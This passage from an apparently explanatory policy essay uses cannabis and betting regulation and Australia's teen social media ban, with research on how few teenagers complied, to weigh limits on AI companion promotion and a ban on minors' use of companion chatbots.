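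Canada legalised cannabis but restricts its promotion, and use levelled off within two years. In the United States, legal betting companies advertise heavily, and wagers were still growing after seven years. The comparison is imperfect because one measure counts users and the other dollars, and the products differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that a government can make a product lawful without letting companies promote it freely. For AI, that would mean limits on advertising, on messages that urge users to come back and on payment by hours of use.

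Limits on promotion don't fully address the worry about lobbying, because companies can campaign to weaken them later. Utah's agreement with Doctronic offers some protection because it is temporary. The company has to justify renewing it, instead of the regulator having to justify ending it.

### The case for a leaky ban

A ban can be worth having even if most people ignore it. If it stops only 5 percent of use, that may still be many thousands of children across a whole country. The Australian government defends its social media ban by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Many teenagers drink, but few people conclude from this that shops should sell them alcohol. On this view, the law also helps parents who want to say no and changes what people regard as normal.

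Attitudes did change in Australia. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent in three months, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. eSafety cautions that publicity and events abroad may explain some of the change, since the platforms had removed relatively few accounts.

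Those changes did not keep most teenagers off the platforms. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, found that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying four months after the ban began, and only about 5 percent two months later. Teenagers said they would comply only if at least two-thirds of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. At 25 percent compliance, the typical teenager had a reason to return, and each return gave the others another reason. If stricter enforcement had pushed compliance above two-thirds, the same social pressure might have kept it there.

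A norm can therefore support a ban once enough people follow it, but under a weakly enforced ban that may never happen. Max Planck Society's *Social media*, an account of the same research, stresses the need to win over influential teenagers. Cass Sunstein, a co-author of the paper, suggests in an interview with Harvard Gazette (2026) that a government could recruit admired young people to say they are happier offline, or persuade groups of friends to leave social media together.

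The appeal of companion chatbots depends less on whether friends use them than the appeal of social media does. A teenager who stops talking to a Character.AI character loses no contact with classmates, so one person can quit without waiting for others. This should make a ban on minors' use easier to sustain when few people comply. But chatbot use is also private, so friends can't see whether someone has stopped and can't put much pressure on them to stop.
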